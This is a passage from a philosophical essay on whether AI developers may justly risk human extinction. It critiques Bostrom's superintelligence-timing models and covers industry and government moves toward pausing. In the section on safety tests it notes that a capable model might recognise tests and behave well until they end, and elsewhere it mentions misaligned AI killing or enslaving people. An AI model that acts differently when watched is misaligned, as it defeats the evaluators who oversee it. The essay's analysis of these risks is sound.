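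On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) describes its three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually a global agreement would include China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to do the same, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

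Two days later President Trump, who had already said the idea would give China an advantage, called it a "sick conspiracy". The heads of three leading companies had publicly agreed that they ought to slow down, but the government best placed to make them do so refused. Amodei has also written that the measures Anthropic and others had campaigned for until then, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough".

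The companies have offered much less than they have endorsed. In a second essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic would adopt 14 days on its own as an experiment. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to the point of no return, the 14-day wait would delay the end by 6 × 14, or 84 days. A company that waits alone falls behind, but this is a stronger reason to want a rule for everyone than to offer only two weeks until there is one.

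Governments have moved more slowly still. At a summit in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The November agreement also concerns how armies use AI and would not slow anyone building a stronger model.

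The two leaders disagreed on the wider question, but not in the way the developers' argument suggests. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi may not mean it, and nobody has yet tested him with a detailed proposal. Still, it was China's president who asked for cooperation, which counts against the claim that China would never cooperate. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world.

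Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he wants in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. People should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should have grounds to trust that AI serves good ends. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls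 for global action* (2026). Burnham did not propose a halt, but if the institute is right, a rule that humans must always keep control would forbid building more powerful systems until someone found that proof.

Some American politicians want a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and other legislative proposals would suspend AI progress until there is federal oversight. The president opposes them, and a halt would conflict with the companies' plans and financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at one that could exceed $1 trillion, and investors will want growth. An international ban would also need inspectors whom rival governments trusted.

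These obstacles are serious, and an agreement could easily fail. But Justice Baldwin told the jury in the Holmes case that nobody can plead necessity before exhausting the ordinary means of escape. The companies haven't yet signed an agreement to stop together, and the two governments haven't tried to negotiate one. The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that one firm would find the danger very hard to avoid alone, but nobody has shown that the firms and governments can't avoid it together.

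### If the risk really is unavoidable

Suppose the sceptics are right. Every attempt at an agreement fails, some firm is certain to build the system, and nobody can get the chance of everybody dying below 8%. The people exposed would then be more like the passengers in the lifeboat than the ten at supper, since nobody could return them to safety.

Even if competition made the risk unavoidable, AI developers would have no use for a lottery like the one for places in a lifeboat. If AI kills everyone, there are no places to allocate, and if it doesn't, nobody has to give one up. Everyone faces the same 8% risk because of the kind of danger it is, so a developer shouldn't take credit for the odds being equal.

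Some of the catastrophes that the Delphi experts had in mind are smaller, and would kill a million people but leave billions alive. If an engineered disease were spreading and there was too little medicine, a lottery might be a fair way to allocate it among patients with equal claims. But the lottery would have no bearing on whether somebody should have built the system that helped to make the disease.

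A lottery could also decide which firm builds. In the two-firm example, one builder is safer than two, so A and B might draw straws for the right to build, reducing the risk from 10% to 8%. But Stone thinks people should use every relevant reason before they turn to chance, and a difference in safety between the two systems is a relevant reason. If A's system has a 6% chance of killing everyone and B's has a 10% chance, a fair draw between them gives an average risk of 8%, while choosing A gives 6%.

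## Is building superintelligence like risky surgery for a fatal condition?

An AI developer who blames competition admits that people would be safer if everybody stopped. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether they would be in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The stranger seems wrong to start his machine mainly because the ten people next door are safe until he does. Bostrom argues that with AI, nobody is safe to begin with, because everyone alive is going to die.

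Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. His patient has advanced coronary disease and can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill her at once, but if it works she will have many more years in better health. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does.

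People's mortality alone can't excuse risking their lives, or it would excuse any murder, including the stranger blowing up the ten people at supper. The surgery comparison works only if superintelligence would treat the condition that would otherwise kill people. The argument therefore depends on how likely the treatment is to succeed and how much longer people would live if it did.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

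Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, *L*<sub>0</sub> the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L*<sub>1</sub> the number they can expect if the launch goes well. A failed launch leaves nobody any years, so launching gives people (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> years on average. That is an improvement if

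(1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> > *L*<sub>0</sub>, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>.

He sets *L*<sub>0</sub> at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. For *L*<sub>1</sub> he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person can expect to live 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Since 40 is 1/35 of 1,400, launching raises life expectancy as long as *p* is below 34/35, or about 97%.

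The argument works with far less than 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or a third. At Evan Hubinger's odds of one in ten, launching breaks even when *L*<sub>1</sub> is 40/0.9, or 44.4 years, so it would raise the average person's life expectancy if success added four and a half years.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, and in the comments he denied that its model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy rises under its assumptions. He also said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that even a large risk could be compatible with longer lives on average.

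Average life expectancy doesn't show who gets the extra years, though. One commenter questioned the assumption that everyone would live longer. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, the average would rise by less than five hours. Others pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, but a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people controlling a well-designed one, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model could also be too pessimistic, since Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

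### When is it worth waiting?

A heart patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, and Bostrom's second model includes a similar benefit from delay. In the model, everyone now alive has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until superintelligence is launched, while safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year.

Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence is 10% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives each person a 90% chance of a very long life. After a year's wait, the launch would be 91% likely to succeed, but each person would have only a 97.5% chance of surviving until then, so their overall chance would fall to 88.7%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises their overall chance from 50% to about 53.6%, and the best time to launch is after 9.4 years.

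The general rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk is about 19%. If the risk halves each year, the launch should come when it is about 3%. Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough, while hardly any progress leaves little to wait for.

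Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. He first discounts the future at 3% a year, so that a year of life about 23 years away counts half as much as a year now. This makes the 1,400 years less attractive. Next he supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive again. Finally he lets each extra year count for less than the one before. This reflects the caution of most people, who would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

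The table shows the result of each change. The second column, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never. The last two columns give the best waiting time if the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| What the model counts | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
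| Years, discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The 97% depends heavily on valuing a year in the thirtieth century as much as next year. But even in the most cautious row, the accepted risks are far greater than those Hubinger fears. If the risk starts at 50%, people who follow the model in the last row launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

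The 1 in 40 death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. It gives the right life expectancy, but most people die old, so fewer people alive today will die in the next few years than a constant rate implies. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year when the risk is 10% raises each person's chance of a very long life from 90% to 90.3%, so waiting is slightly better after all. If the risk is 5%, launching is still better.

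In a more elaborate model he separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it. He assumes that safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the finished system. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then usually between a few months and a few years, and it can be best to reach that pause quickly, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the technology is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

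This advice depends on safety research speeding up at the end. If it doesn't, a developer who hurried will have a dangerous system and little idea how to make it safe. The advice also depends on the developer being able to stop, and Bostrom acknowledges that the leading companies are only a few months apart. He doubts that governments would do much better. A badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or it could become permanent.

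He also adds safety tests to the model. A system that has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to launch or wait. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but delays launch by about a year and a half. This reduction in risk would disappear if the system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which Häggström thinks a capable enough model could do.

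### The people who don't count

Bostrom adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people now alive. This is unusual for him, because much of his earlier work stresses how many future lives human extinction would prevent. In a 2003 paper he showed that, if those lives count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He left the perspective that includes future people for later work, which he told the forum "might never get done".

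Bostrom said in the comments that he regards the person-affecting perspective as only one possible part of a more plausible view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that a person-affecting calculation still makes no more sense as a basis for public decisions than the calculations of a sociopath. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives.

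Habryka is surely right about the politicians. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, but they then have to make their conclusions conditional on that view. The closing section of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't matter.

Another commenter tested how much the condition matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the purely selfish choice is to launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19% and life expectancy is 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk to about 6% and leave them with a life expectancy of 1,008 years.

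People now alive also care about one another. Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall, because younger people who want an earlier launch to save their parents balance out grandparents who want a later one for their grandchildren's sake. But a grandmother may also want her grandchildren to have children, and his calculation gives that wish no weight.

### One operation on eight billion people

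The heart patient can refuse the operation, and if she accepts and the surgeon fails, only she dies. A failed superintelligence launch kills everyone, including those who would have refused the risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent" and calls this "shockingly elitist". He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This goes further than the well-informed elections he asked for in 2025, since no country's voters can consent for the rest of the world.

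Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but he is an example himself. Bostrom thinks older people have more reason to want an early launch, yet Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds the idea of rushing abhorrent.

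Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, made a similar objection on the forum. He said the analysis leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner choose the date of the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the pros and cons to help her choose. He expects decisions about AI to come from a less than ideal process anyway, and wants to know which way people should try to push it.

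That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, since telling a patient her odds is not the same as operating on her. But it also means that a favourable result wouldn't entitle anyone to launch, just as good odds wouldn't entitle a surgeon to operate while the patient was asking for more time. Häggström worries that people will forget this. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit expected readers to use the paper in the same way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

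Even if everyone wanted the operation eventually, they wouldn't all want it at the same time. Suppose again that the operation's risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, while waiting that year lowers the operation's risk by a percentage point. She should wait for well over a decade. An 80-year-old who has a 5% chance of dying within the year should have the operation now. A hospital can operate on them at different times, but a developer has to choose one date for everyone.

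Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching sooner. These people may have the strongest claim to a cure, but the young lose the most years if the launch fails. Whichever date the developer picks, some people face a risk that is against their interests so that others can have the operation in time.

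A good surgeon also tells the patient about other treatments. Bostrom agrees that if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people should wait longer. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall early to the level he expects after a successful launch. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait about 50 years.

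A commenter objected that Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is in the next few decades, and treats it as a variation when it should be part of the main comparison. Another thought it wrong to assume that people must either build superintelligence or give up hope of great advances, since less powerful and less independent AI systems could also speed up medicine. A third thought cryonics, the preservation of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, a better bet than superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, but said that the medicine has advanced slowly so far and would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide if it were expensive. He thought that AI short of superintelligence might help, and took this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

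He may be right, but this doesn't supply the missing estimate. The heart patient has months to live and no other treatment, whereas the average person has 40 years left in which doctors might find one. If ordinary research has a good chance of adding decades to people's lives, *L*<sub>0</sub> is larger than 40 and the case for launching soon is weaker.

### A lottery with the same odds

A commenter on the forum turned the simplest model into a lottery. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity, chosen at random, 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97% now. Each person would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, more than the 40 they can expect otherwise. In the model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the lottery horrifying. The launch is arguably worse, because the lottery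 leaves survivors who can have children.

The same comparison holds when the risk is lower. A launch with a 10% risk gives each person the same prospects as a fair lottery that kills 800 million people and gives everyone else 1,400 years of life.

Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance. He added that Harris's survival lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians. His first answer may apply to a government that merely declines to ban AI, but it applies much less to the company, which would be launching the system itself. On his second answer, it is an advantage of the launch that if it kills anyone it kills everyone, and few people who reject the lottery will find that reassuring. Someone who accepts the lottery might also accept the launch. Anyone else needs a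 reason for the launch besides the average number of years people would live.

Bostrom's argument can easily be restated as a lottery, but it doesn't depend on fair odds. Suppose a launch exposed half of humanity to a 5% risk and the other half to 15%. People in the second group could complain of unfairness, but with his figures they could still expect 0.85 × 1,400 = 1,190 years, so by his test they should want the launch. Now suppose everyone faced the same 10% risk, but success would add only two years to the 40 that people could expect without the launch. A launch would then lower their expectation to 0.9 × 42 = 37.8 years, even though they shared the risk equally.

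If the argument succeeds, the risk is justified because people can expect to gain from it. Frick defends the random vaccine in a similar way, but he requires it to be better for each child than any other available option, and an average over the whole population can't establish that. Stone's reasons for drawing lots play no part in this justification. The heart patient agrees to the bypass because she expects to live longer, and knowing that the surgeon gives all his patients the same odds wouldn't help her decide.
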